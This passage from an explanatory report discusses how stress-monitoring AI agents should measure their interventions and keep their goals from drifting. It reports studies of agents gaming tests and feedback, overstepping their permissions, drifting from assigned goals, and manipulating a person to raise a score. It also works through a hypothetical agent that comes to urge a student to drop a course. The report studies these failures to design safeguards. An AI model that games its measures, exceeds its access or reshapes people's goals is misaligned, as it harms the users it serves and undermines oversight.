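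Some agents learn from the before-and-after figure. In the stress-coping trial with parents, Ben Yehuda and colleagues calculated the algorithm's reward as the change in stress ratings from before to after each exercise. This does little harm if the algorithm uses every exercise at equally stressful moments, because natural recovery then inflates all the rewards equally. But if it uses one exercise only at the most stressful moments, that exercise will get the highest reward whether or not it works best.

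### Why the strongest action gets the credit

Now suppose an agent responds to a high score by dimming the lights. If the score is still high five minutes later, it suggests a breathing exercise, and after that it plays a guided meditation, repeating it until the score falls. None of these actions has any effect, but each episode of stress has a 50% chance of ending in any five-minute period. After 100 episodes, the agent's record looks like this:

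| Action | Episodes in which the agent used it | Episodes that ended after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dimming the lights | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Breathing exercise | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Guided meditation | 25 | 25 (100%) |

The meditation appears to work every time because the agent keeps playing it until the episode ends. EarStreAM, the office earpiece, likewise adds meditation segments until heart rate returns to baseline.

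Counting every attempt separately would correct this table. The 25 episodes that reached the meditation would need about 50 attempts, so its success rate would also be 50%. But counting attempts fails if episodes have a typical length. Suppose the stress comes from a 15-minute meeting, and the agent tries the lights at the start, the breathing exercise after five minutes and the meditation after ten. The meditation will seem to work every time, and the other two will seem to fail, because the meeting ends five minutes after the meditation starts. The agent would conclude that this person needs strong interventions.

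### How the policy selects its own evidence

Comparing moments when the agent acted with moments when it didn't doesn't solve the problem, because under its policy the agent acts at moments that already differ from the others. For example, the agent might always act at a score of 70, never act at 50, and again have no effect.

| Agent's choice | Score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|
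| Acts | 70 | 60 |
| Does nothing | 50 | 50 |

Comparing stress before and after the action wrongly suggests that it lowers stress by 10 points, while comparing moments with and without the action wrongly suggests that it leaves people 10 points worse off.

This agent always intervenes at a score of 70, so it has no record of what happens at that score when it stays silent. Analysts therefore can't compare moments with and without an intervention at the same starting score, and more data from the same policy won't help. A policy that sometimes stays silent at 70 would still bias the comparison if it used information that the score leaves out. For example, a language model might stay silent because the person wrote that their meeting was nearly over. Those moments would have had better outcomes anyway, and to correct for this, the analyst would need to know all the information that affected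 the model's decision.

### Randomising at each decision point

In a micro-randomised trial, software randomly decides at each decision point whether to intervene, so the same person provides many moments with the intervention and many without it to compare. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes HeartSteps II, a year-long walking-app study that randomises walking suggestions five times a day.

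If the probability of intervening is the same every time, the estimate of the effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = (mean outcome after intervening) − (mean outcome after doing nothing).

In the running example, suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever the score reaches 70 to choose between a breathing exercise and doing nothing. The next reading averages 57 after the exercise and 60 after nothing, so the effect of the exercise is −3 points. An agent that looked only at what happened after its own actions would have recorded an effect of −13, the whole drop from 70 to 57. The coin toss makes natural recovery equally likely in both cases, so the difference between them reflects the exercise.

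An effect this small takes many decisions to detect. The readings that follow a score of 70 have a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, so 300 decisions made by coin toss would give an estimate with a standard error of about 1 point. One person who reached 70 twice a day would need 150 days to provide that many. Thirty people could do it in five days, but the result would be an average that might not apply to any one of them.

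The probability of intervening doesn't have to be 50%, but the analysis has to account for it. Suppose a person spends equal numbers of decision points at 70 and at 50, and the agent intervenes 80% of the time at 70 and 20% of the time at 50. If the action has no effect, the expected reading is 58 after intervening and 52 after doing nothing, so the action falsely appears to do 6 points of harm. Comparing readings separately for decision points at 70 and at 50 brings the expected difference back to zero. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) builds on this idea by randomising separately at stressed and unstressed moments, so that researchers can test whether a prompt works when the person is under stress.

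A program therefore has to record π(a∣h), the probability of the action it took, when it acts. Language models don't provide that number reliably. One solution is to let the model propose an action and have ordinary software choose at random whether to carry it out. Comparing outcomes with and without the proposed action then measures the effect of following the model's proposals.

The outcome also has to be measured at the same interval after the decision, whether or not the agent intervened. This is easy to get wrong, as one of the trials below illustrates. A difference in the next reading doesn't show whether the person will be better off next month. To learn that, researchers have to randomly assign each person to one version of the agent.

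### Two trials of exercises triggered by the heart

Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger (2025), in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress*, tested whether a one-minute exercise works better when timed by a sensor. Their participants, mostly students in their early twenties, wore a heart monitor for four days. On the first day, software estimated how much each person's heart rate variability fell when they moved. On the next three days, it checked for drops that movement didn't explain. If variability was well below the predicted value in 13 of the last 28 minutes, the person's phone prompted them to do an exercise and rate their stress before and after it. The sensor could not trigger another prompt for the next 60 minutes. Other prompts arrived at random times.

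| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 60 | 50 |
| Exercise | Slow breathing, six breaths a minute | Mindful breathing or attention to a nearby object, chosen at random |
| People who received any sensor-triggered prompt | 20 | 44 |
| Average number of sensor-triggered prompts per person | 4.1 | 14.4 |
| Average change in stress, on a scale of 1 to 5 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Did sensor timing reduce stress more than random timing? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
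| Did heart rate variability rise more after sensor-triggered prompts? | Yes | Yes |

Brooding also fell by about 0.1 points in both studies, again with no significant difference between sensor-based and random timing. Sensor-based timing therefore had a better effect on the heart than random timing did, but not on how people felt.

Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the fall in stress after the random prompts, because random prompts aren't timed to moments of high stress. But no one was randomly assigned to do nothing, so the exercises may not have caused the fall. Schwerdtfeger and colleagues suggest that any one-minute break might have helped. They also acknowledge that people may have answered differently because they were rating themselves a second time, or because they wanted to give the answer they thought was expected.

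Natural recovery is the obvious possible explanation for the change in heart rate variability. In study 1, variability was about 30% lower before a sensor-triggered prompt than before a random one, and this gap narrowed by about a third in the ten minutes after the exercise. Because the trigger selected moments when variability was low, the gap would normally shrink even without the exercise.

To check for natural recovery, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues searched the recordings for "virtual" triggers, moments that met the sensor's criteria but produced no prompt, for instance because of the 60-minute silence. In both studies, variability rose significantly more after real triggers than after virtual ones, and they conclude that spontaneous recovery can't account for the result.

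This check is valuable, but weaker than random assignment. Many of the virtual triggers probably fell within an hour of an earlier exercise, when the person's variability was still low despite that intervention. Such episodes may be harder to recover from than the ones that produced a prompt. Randomly suppressing half of the prompts at the moment of the trigger would have given a clearer answer with little extra effort.

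The best causal evidence from the two studies is a narrower comparison in study 2, which did randomise the type of exercise. After a sensor trigger, variability rose more during mindful breathing than during an exercise in which people paid attention to an object. This difference was absent in the ten minutes after the exercise, and the two exercises had similar effects on stress.

The trials found no benefit of timing for felt stress, but this isn't conclusive either. In study 1, only a third of the participants received any sensor-triggered prompts. Average stress before the exercises was only 2.23 out of 5 in study 1 and 1.91 in study 2, which left little room for improvement. Still, the trials undermine the assumption that a moment chosen by a sensor must be a better time for an exercise.

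### Trials that compared a prompt with nothing

In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) randomised whether to send a message, which Schwerdtfeger and colleagues had not done. For two weeks, 38 people who were trying to quit smoking wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors. Several times a day, an app either sent a short mindfulness or motivational message or sent nothing. About half of these decisions were followed by a questionnaire.

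The main analysis covered the 16 people who wore the sensors for at least eight days and completed at least 60% of the exercises. In the final week, their negative mood averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a message and 2.07 after no message. That difference of 0.09 was the only significant result among nine outcomes, each tested in three periods. If these 27 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time at the study's significance threshold. They were not fully independent, so this figure is approximate.

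The trial also did not test its messages at the most important moments. The stress detector was too strict and the smoking detector was misconfigured, so only 11 completed questionnaires followed detected stress or smoking. Vinci and colleagues excluded these and analysed the moments that the sensors had classified as calm or smoke-free. A message intended for a crisis could easily look weak when tested only at those moments.

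The before-and-after results from the same study look much better. Among all 38 people, perceived stress and craving fell, confidence about not smoking rose, and 13 people had stopped smoking by the end of treatment. But everyone also received counselling and nicotine replacement, and stress and craving change on their own in the first days after quitting, so these results don't show whether the messages contributed a great deal or almost nothing.

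Battalio, Conroy and colleagues (2021) designed *Sense2Stop* to test the effect of prompts at stressed moments directly. They planned to enrol 75 smokers, classify each minute as stressed or not, and randomise both kinds of minute to a stress-management prompt or no prompt. The main outcome was whether the person was stressed at any time in the next two hours. A copy of the registry entry at trials.co lists the trial as completed, but its main result does not appear to have been published. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* used recordings from before the participants quit, and only 45 of the 75 had enough sensor data for that analysis.

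A smaller pilot did randomise what people were told to do when stressed. In *Feasibility and preliminary effects of an individually customizable ecological momentary stress management*, Tschenett, Dreisörner and colleagues (2026) had 27 psychology students report whenever they felt stressed. An app then told them either to choose an exercise, such as a breathing meditation or music, or to carry on as usual. Stress and negative mood fell significantly after the exercises.

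The two conditions allowed different amounts of time for recovery. Without an exercise, students rated their stress again 20 minutes after the report, but with one, they rated it 20 minutes after finishing the exercise, which gave them an extra 5 to 20 minutes to recover. Suppose that a student's stress is 20 points above normal and the excess halves every 20 minutes. The excess will be 10 points after 20 minutes and about 6 after 35, so a 15-minute exercise with no effect would appear to reduce stress by about 4 points.

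*Proximal Effects of a Transdiagnostic, Ecological Momentary Intervention for Enhancing Resilience* is a secondary analysis of EMIcompass, a programme for young people seeking help with their mental health. After adjustment for how strongly each person reacted to stress at the previous questionnaire, completing a task had almost no association with stress reactivity at the next questionnaire (−0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.06). Participants chose whether to complete a task, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but it gives no sign of a large immediate benefit.

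A much larger trial, described in *Adaptive Just-in-Time Intervention to Reduce Everyday Stress Responses* (Johnson, Zawadzki and colleagues, 2025), could help to settle the matter. It enrolled 213 adults and planned to randomise two to brief exercises for every one assigned to a control group. Both groups answer eight surveys a day and have access to general education about stress, but only the first group receives exercises, which are given when a person's answers show a stronger stress response than usual. The control group will show how quickly people recover from such responses without an exercise. Enrolment finished in June 2023, but no results appear to have been published, and a registry copy on Syfrah lists only the protocol.

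### Does learning what works for each person help?

Agents that learn from experience also rely on the assumption that finding the best intervention for each person will leave them less stressed. *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care* (Goodwin, Chandereng et al., 2026) tested this without an AI agent in 212 people with elevated stress, who were randomised to two groups. Half took part in a personal trial, using recordings for mindfulness, yoga and brisk walking in two-week blocks, and then received a report on which technique had reduced their stress most. The other half used the same recordings as they liked and got no recommendation. Everyone then chose one technique for the final two weeks.

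Momentary stress, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell by an average of 0.50 points in the personalised group and 0.31 in the other (p = 0.496). If personalisation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. People in both groups needed a high stress score to enter the trial, so some improvement was likely even without an intervention.

Of the 81 people who received a recommendation and chose a technique, only 41 followed the recommendation. Compared with standard care, stress fell by a further 0.66 points in those who followed the advice (p = 0.049) and barely changed in those who ignored it. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that personalisation may work for people who act on it, but warn that this analysis was unplanned and may be biased.

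The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion. Randomisation made the two original groups comparable, but the people who followed the advice selected themselves. They may have been more motivated or had more free time. The standard-care group contained similar people, but the analysis could not identify them because they had no recommendation to follow. Taste probably played a part too, since 64% of the people advised to walk did so, compared with 43% of those advised to try mindfulness and 40% of those advised to do yoga. The successful subgroup therefore contained many people whose report recommended what they already liked. Its result also barely reached significance, and was the only one of the 14 comparisons in that analysis to do so.

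An agent could make the same mistake by judging its advice only on days when the person follows it. Those are often days when the person has the time and energy to recover anyway. A fair comparison includes every time the agent gave the advice, whether or not the person followed it.

### When randomisation is acceptable

One objection to randomisation is that it withholds help. On some bad afternoons, an agent that could have offered a breathing exercise will be randomly assigned to offer nothing.

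The usual defence of withholding prompts at random is that nobody yet knows whether they help, and the trials above support this for stress prompts. Vinci and colleagues found one small difference among 16 people, and the pilot by Tschenett and colleagues gave the exercises extra time, which could have made them look more effective. Prompts also interrupt people, so withholding one has some benefit even if prompts help. An agent that keeps changing its actions and observing the results is already experimenting on the person, and without randomisation it learns less while exposing them to the same uncertainty.

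Researchers can also withhold the prompt while keeping the help available. In both smoking studies, participants could open the exercises whenever they liked. Keeping the exercises available makes the measured effect smaller, because some people in the no-prompt condition will do one anyway, but it lets designers find out whether the agent should interrupt.

Once a prompt has clearly helped a person in a certain situation, it is hard to justify withholding it half the time. In HeartSteps II, a learning algorithm sets the probability of a walking suggestion. *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress* reports a response-adaptive trial, which changes the chance of receiving each option as results come in. An agent could likewise withhold a useful prompt one time in ten instead of half the time. It would learn more slowly, but it would still detect if the prompt stopped working.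 If it always sent the prompt, it would have nothing to compare the results with.

*Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the rule used in the stop-smoking study, that software may randomise only when every option would be appropriate at that moment. The study's software never randomised while a participant was driving or had turned on the phone's privacy mode. The same rule excludes many decisions in medicine. When a person's glucose is dangerously low, giving no carbohydrate isn't an appropriate option. An agent also can't randomise whether to tell the person if an infusion set may have failed, or how to respond to someone who talks about suicide. It could still randomise something harmless, such as whether a routine reminder to change the set arrives in the morning or the evening.

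Even when every option is safe, an agent should ask for the person's consent before it randomises anything and explain that it will sometimes stay silent on purpose. Participants in trials such as those by Schwerdtfeger and colleagues gave written consent, and an ethics committee had approved the plan. Buying a watch and installing an agent involves neither step. If the person refuses randomisation, the agent can still offer exercises, but it should record any recovery that follows without counting it as proof that the exercise worked.

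## Keeping the goal and the agent's memory from drifting

An agent can measure the effect of its exercises correctly and still work towards the wrong goal. Over a term or a year, it summarises what the person has told it, breaks the task into smaller ones and rewrites its notes, and any of these steps can change the goal.

What the person wants, the agent's record of it, and the agent's current sub-goal can all change. Sub-goals are supposed to change, sometimes several times a day. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary sub-goal coming to dominate the overall goal, as when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needed. An engineer can detect this by comparing the sub-goal with the record. But the record may be wrong because the agent misread the request or the person changed their mind, and then somebody has to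 ask the person what they want.

### From "help me cope" to "discourage demanding work"

Suppose a student with a stress-tracking watch asks an agent for help getting through a hard school term. The hardest part is a chemistry course that the student chose and wants to finish.

| Week | Agent's working goal | Reason for the change | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Help me cope with a hard term" | The student's own words | Suggests breathing exercises before laboratory classes |
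| 2 | Reduce stress | The agent shortens the request when it summarises the conversation | The same |
| 4 | Keep the stress score below 40 | The agent needs something to measure | Suggests more exercises on days above 40 |
| 7 | Discourage demanding work | The score passes 40 mainly on chemistry days | Suggests skipping study sessions, then dropping the course |

The agent lost the original goal in week 2. A reader can check this by finding an outcome that satisfies the new wording but defeats the old one. Dropping chemistry reduces stress, but it isn't a way of coping with the term the student wanted. The week 4 change adds the problem of Goodhart's law, and the week 7 change is a fairly logical way to keep the score below 40. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might approve all three revisions.

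The loss is hard to notice because the agent behaves the same way in week 2 as in week 1. To catch it, the software would have to keep the student's exact words and record the date, author and evidence for each later version. The week 2 entry would then show that the agent wrote "Reduce stress" based on its own summary, with no message from the student. A student who saw that entry could have replied that they didn't mind some stress as long as they passed chemistry.

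### How a mistaken belief confirms itself

By week 7 the agent has also stored the belief that demanding work is harming the student. It suggests postponing an evening of chemistry, the student agrees, the score falls, and the agent records the fall as confirmation. But the score would have fallen whether or not the work was harmful, because resting on the sofa is less arousing than studying chemistry.

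Suppose the agent starts out 60% sure of its belief, or odds of 3 to 2. It assumes a fall in the score is twice as likely if the belief is true than if it is false, so each fall doubles the odds. After five postponed evenings, the odds are 48 to 1 and the agent is 98% sure. But each fall was equally likely either way, so the agent should still be 60% sure.

Randomising the suggestion would not correct this error. A micro-randomised trial would correctly show that postponing work lowers the score, but the mistake is to infer that a lower score means less harm. Testing that inference takes other evidence, such as the student's marks or their own account of the evenings when they did work, and the agent's advice makes those evenings rarer. If the postponed work piles up and the score jumps before a deadline, the agent can count that as confirmation too.

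When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, many agent programs replace the older history with a summary, which can lead the agent to act on its own guesses. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied the summaries that OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, wrote during 90 tasks in simulated apps. The summaries mixed facts returned by the apps with the summariser's own plans and interpretations, and the agent could not tell them apart afterwards. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in what the apps had returned, and 3 others contradicted it.

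In 15 of the failures, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't asked for. This is the same kind of error as "reduce stress". The original instruction was still in the agent's context, because the software never summarises it. Keeping the person's words there doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them, especially when a newer paraphrase lists a concrete next step.

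Min and Chen found no source for about 86% of the entries under "pending user asks". Unsupported entries would be a concern in a system like NeuroLoop, which keeps revising its reading of what the person is asking for. However, the 86% could include faithful restatements of the original instruction, because Min and Chen did not count that instruction as a source. Their analysis also started from failed runs, so it can't show how often an unsupported entry does damage.

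The proposed remedy is a second model that compares each entry with the apps' output and the previous summary, and deletes entries that have no source in either. Across two sets of tasks and two agent models, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The check has to run every time because the summariser keeps adding unsupported plans, and only about a fifth of these came from the previous summary. The weak point for an agent that runs for months is that the previous summary counts as a source, so a false entry that passes the check once can be used to justify keeping it in later summaries.

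### Experiments on goal drift

Nobody appears to have measured goal drift in an agent that monitors a person's physiological data. The experiments so far have used simulated trading, hospital queues, office work and programming.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. A model received one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and then read news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. The main drift score subtracts the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal from the share in a run without this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

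Over 30 simulated quarters, all four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, which resembles a loop with sub-goals, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, and then switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The models more often failed by leaving old investments in place than by making bad new ones. A health agent could similarly accept a corrected goal but leave the rest breaks it had added under the old one in the person's calendar.

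Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the history with one repeated token produced little drift, so distance from the instruction was probably not the main cause. Filling it with nonsense replies from the agent produced much more, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

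Newer models drift less on their own, but they can continue the drift of a model they replace. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using explicit instructions, and found almost no drift. Each model then took over for ten quarters from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash (without extended reasoning) and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. This matters for a wearable because its owner may replace the model several times while keeping the same history. A new model might do better with the person's goal and a few checked facts than with a full transcript of the previous model's decisions, though the paper did not test this.

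They also told agents to order an emergency-room queue by insurance status while patients died and administrators urged them to put the sickest first. Most models followed the instruction for all 45 steps, and most returned to it after taking over from a model that had drifted. In this test, an agent that drifted would have treated patients more humanely. A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its stated goal, so a low score is desirable only if the goal is right.

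A model can also drift towards values it already holds. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row. One instruction told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to run it. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much better at following instructions that favoured security or privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way on privacy, so the direction depends on the model. If training has made a model protective of people, a few weeks of high stress readings might similarly push it towards discouraging demanding work, but this is a guess that someone should test.

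Agents can also exceed their permissions, and greater capability doesn't solve this. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. For example, an agent asked to draft an email from one contact record might also search a manager's mailbox. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although no attacker was involved and at least one model had completed most of the tasks within bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and overstepped in 57%. Collecting too much data was the most common fault, but the model also went beyond what the user had asked for in about 16% of tasks.

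These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, so they don't estimate how often it oversteps in ordinary use. They are still hard to reconcile with the near-zero drift that Menon and colleagues found, unless the results differ because one test stated its limits more clearly. The trading agents had one explicit goal, while many of the limits in the second study came from professional norms that a person would take for granted. A person would also take for granted a limit like "don't talk me out of my degree."

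### Repeated feedback without retraining

An agent can get better at raising a score without any change to its weights, because it reads the results of its earlier attempts. In 2024 Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking when it has harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent that writes social media posts to attract attention rereads its earlier posts and writes more provocative ones. This raises engagement but also makes the posts more toxic, and the toxicity can grow with each round of feedback.

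Later studies have mostly used programming, where hidden tests can show whether the work has improved. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models false feedback by swapping the expected answers of two test cases in each of 184 problems. The models could revise their programs over several turns, and each turn showed them one failing test, which might be a false one. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving on the same kind of problem when the feedback was correct.

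For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem. After writing a correct program that failed an incorrect test, the model treated the failure as a sign that it had misunderstood the task, and solved a different one. A stress score that rises during a happy reunion is misleading in the same way. An agent that has been helping someone see more of their friends might conclude that the person really wanted peace and quiet.

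Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by including false feedback in training. In one small model, hacking errors fell from 855 to 85. The same model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with accurate feedback, apparently because it had become more reluctant to take correction. A health agent would face the same trade-off, since it should question the watch's readings but still accept the person's corrections.

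More rounds of revision don't reliably help. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents refine 30 programs against visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results persisted as they kept working, and grew in several settings. One agent's 2,900-line compiler just memorised the test inputs.

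The damage lasts longer when the agent saves what it has learned. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt or memory affects every later answer, not just one conversation. In one case it reports, a change to a saved prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but it was no more precise at finding defects.

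### What NeuroLoop's permissions protect

NeuroLoop can save changes of this kind to its own instructions. Kosmyna and Hauptmann allow the agent to modify the harness (apart from a read-only core), its own code and the text files that guide it. The agent may never modify the record of the person's State of Mind, though it adds labels to that record.

| Possible change | Do the rules prevent it? |
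|---|---|
| Altering old recordings so that the person looks calmer | Yes |
| Editing the read-only core | Yes |
| Adding a mistaken label, such as "overwhelmed", to a new recording | No |
| Rewording the person's goal in a text file | No |
| Rewriting the instructions on when to step in | No |
| Pursuing a new sub-goal without editing any file | No |

The rules therefore protect the evidence better than the goal. People state their goals in the same kind of text file that the agent may edit, and Kosmyna and Hauptmann describe no exception for files that contain goals. They want the agent to change itself only in ways that serve the person's goals, but an agent that has misread a goal will check its edits against the wrong one.

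Protecting the recordings is still valuable. In the student's case, someone could look back through them and find that many of the high-scoring chemistry days also had cheerful labels. NeuroLoop may not make that comparison unless asked, because by default it compares periods of 24 hours or less. Longer comparisons can tie up the computer's graphics processor. A seven-week drift would be easy to miss in daily comparisons, so a weekly or monthly comparison is worth the computing time.

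### Goal records, expiry dates and rollback

A safer arrangement would let the agent edit its methods but only propose changes to the goal. The goal record would be a separate file that the person can read and correct, and that the agent cannot write to. For the student it might contain:

- Goal, in the student's words: "Help me cope with a hard term."
- Not to be given up: passing chemistry.
- Review date: the last day of term.
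- Current sub-goal, written by the agent: offer a breathing exercise before laboratory classes. Expires in two weeks.

Ding and colleagues also want people to be able to correct an agent's memory and its model of them, but they did not test whether correction prevents drift. The movie-list failure suggests that a file alone won't be enough. Before the agent adopts a new sub-goal, it or a separate checker should look for a way to achieve the sub-goal that violates the record. "Keep the score below 40" fails this check because dropping chemistry would achieve it.

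Asking the agent what its goal is is an easy extra check. Arike and colleagues found that the models that drifted most were also the most likely to describe the wrong goal. But several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is pursuing its goal, and someone also has to look at what it has been doing.

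Expiry dates address beliefs that were once true but no longer are. "Has an exam on Thursday" should expire on Friday, while "finds evening study stressful" might last two weeks. When a belief expires, the agent should look for fresh evidence or ask the person, because renewing the belief from its own notes would make the expiry date useless. Expiry dates for this kind of memory seem to be untested, and each review adds another question for the person to answer. One short weekly review of the few beliefs that affect the agent's advice would be easier to tolerate than a separate prompt for each.

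Versioned memory lets the person or the developer undo a bad change. Wahi notes that saved text, unlike a model's weights, is easy to inspect, compare and roll back. But even a readable change may have unexpected effects, because one short line can alter much of the agent's behaviour. Restoring the goal file also does not remove what the agent learned while the file was wrong. If the student restores "help me cope" in week 8, the agent's memory may still contain the belief that chemistry is harmful, and the agent could drift back within days. The agent should therefore store each belief with the version of the goal and the observations that produced it, so that a rollback can remove the belief without deleting the original readings.

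### What 20 pieces of feedback can establish

Affective Agent tries to keep bad lessons out of memory by requiring at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity before a preference counts as learned. After the first two days and until that point, the preference is provisional, and emerging patterns have some influence on decisions. Later evidence can overturn even a learned preference.

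The two thresholds prevent different errors. With a decision every five minutes, 20 pieces of feedback could arrive in under two hours, so the five-day rule keeps the agent from drawing lasting conclusions about a person from one bad afternoon. The minimum count makes the agent less likely to mistake luck for an effect. If a person improves half the time whatever the agent does, four successes in a row will happen by chance about 6% of the time, but 15 or more successes in 20 will happen only about 2% of the time.

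Neither threshold protects against a biased measure. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, a lower score followed a useless action about 88% of the time. After 20 such actions, the agent would have about 18 apparent successes and would promote a useless exercise to a learned preference. The rule works better if the feedback comes from randomised comparisons or from the person. The five days can also fall within a single exam week, and a preference learned then may be wrong for the rest of the year.

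Mun and colleagues show that memory helps in their simulator, as it did for the agents that controlled simulated glucose. Without it, the agent chose the right kind of change, such as lighting or temperature, 61% of the time instead of 86%. They did not test the system without the 20-and-5 rule, and their simulated people have the same preferences in every situation. The values 20 and 5 are therefore a reasonable starting point for a designer, but there is no evidence yet that they are better than, say, 10 and 14.

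### When the person has moved on

All these safeguards make the agent's goal harder to change, which is a problem if the person's own goal changes. Suppose in week 7 the student decides, after talking to a tutor, to drop chemistry and take it next year. An agent with a locked goal record could keep sending study reminders for a course the student has left.

Menon and colleagues found this error in some models. They had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then replaced the goal in its original instructions with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The researchers did not announce the change, so the models had to detect it despite a long history of pursuing the old goal. An agent's goal record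 should therefore include an explicit notice that a new goal has replaced an old one, and when.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that agents given only a summary of their history more often kept acting when they should have finished than agents given the full history. The paper lists goal revisions among the most important events in a history, because they should change what the agent does next. For example, a summary that includes the student's 40 study sessions but omits the conversation about dropping the course leaves out the most important fact.

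An agent can't tell from sensor data whether a person has changed their mind. Ding and colleagues give the example of an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided to refuse it, and another reminder is appropriate in only some of these cases. Missed study sessions are just as ambiguous. A sensible rule is to let the agent ask about the goal based on its readings and inferences, but change it only based on the person's answer.

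Even an answer may not be final. A student who writes "I can't do this any more" at midnight may want to leave the course or may just want to go to bed. The agent can stop the study reminders immediately, since a day without them does little harm, and ask about the course the next afternoon. If the student confirms the change, the record should also list what the agent recommended in the weeks before, because seven weeks of advice to avoid demanding work could have contributed to the decision.

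## Preventing the agent from changing the person to suit its measure

Most of the safeguards so far end with a question to the person, who can then reject a false alarm, veto an action or correct the goal record. But the person is also part of the system the agent is optimising, so the agent can raise its score by changing what they want, report or put up with.

An agent that changes the person can do damage even with a perfect measure. This differs from the problem with a stress score, which measures the wrong thing and could be improved by a better measure. Suppose a coaching agent learns from a keen choir singer's weekly rating of how satisfied they are with their life (the figures here are invented). If the agent helps them cope with rehearsals, they give a 5 every week. If it talks them out of the choir, they miss singing and give a 2 for two weeks, then stop caring about it and give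 a 7 every week after that. Over ten weeks, the ratings total 50 if the agent helps and 60 if it talks them out of the choir. Every rating is honest, but by the standards the singer held at the start, each week without the choir deserves a 2, for a total of 20.

A person's reports can also change while what they want stays the same. Someone who learns that a bad rating triggers a ten-minute exercise may start giving good ones, much as some people learn to game a biofeedback signal. Changes in tolerance are harder to notice. A person who has given up objecting to interruptions complains less, and the agent may record this as better timing.

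### Welcome change, dependence and manipulation

An agent has to change people to be useful as a coach. A person who asks to learn slow breathing wants the agent to change them, and the change is welcome if they can later use the skill without the agent.

A person depends on an agent if they cope worse without it than if they had never used it, or if they find it hard to stop using it. Relying on a device isn't always harmful. A person with type 1 diabetes, for example, is better off relying on an insulin pump. Relying on an agent is harmful when it displaces an ability or a relationship that the person wanted to keep. Ding and colleagues want designers to judge agents partly by what people can understand, decide and do after long use, and to give no credit for engagement or dependence.

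Whether an agent is manipulating someone depends on its method. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around that process by deceiving them. A coach that tells the singer "you slept badly after the last three rehearsals" is persuading if it leaves out nothing relevant. If the singer slept just as badly in weeks without rehearsals and the coach doesn't mention this, it is manipulating them, even though the sentence is true.

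All three kinds of change can raise the same score, so the agent can't learn from the score alone which kind it has caused.

### Rewards that the agent can influence

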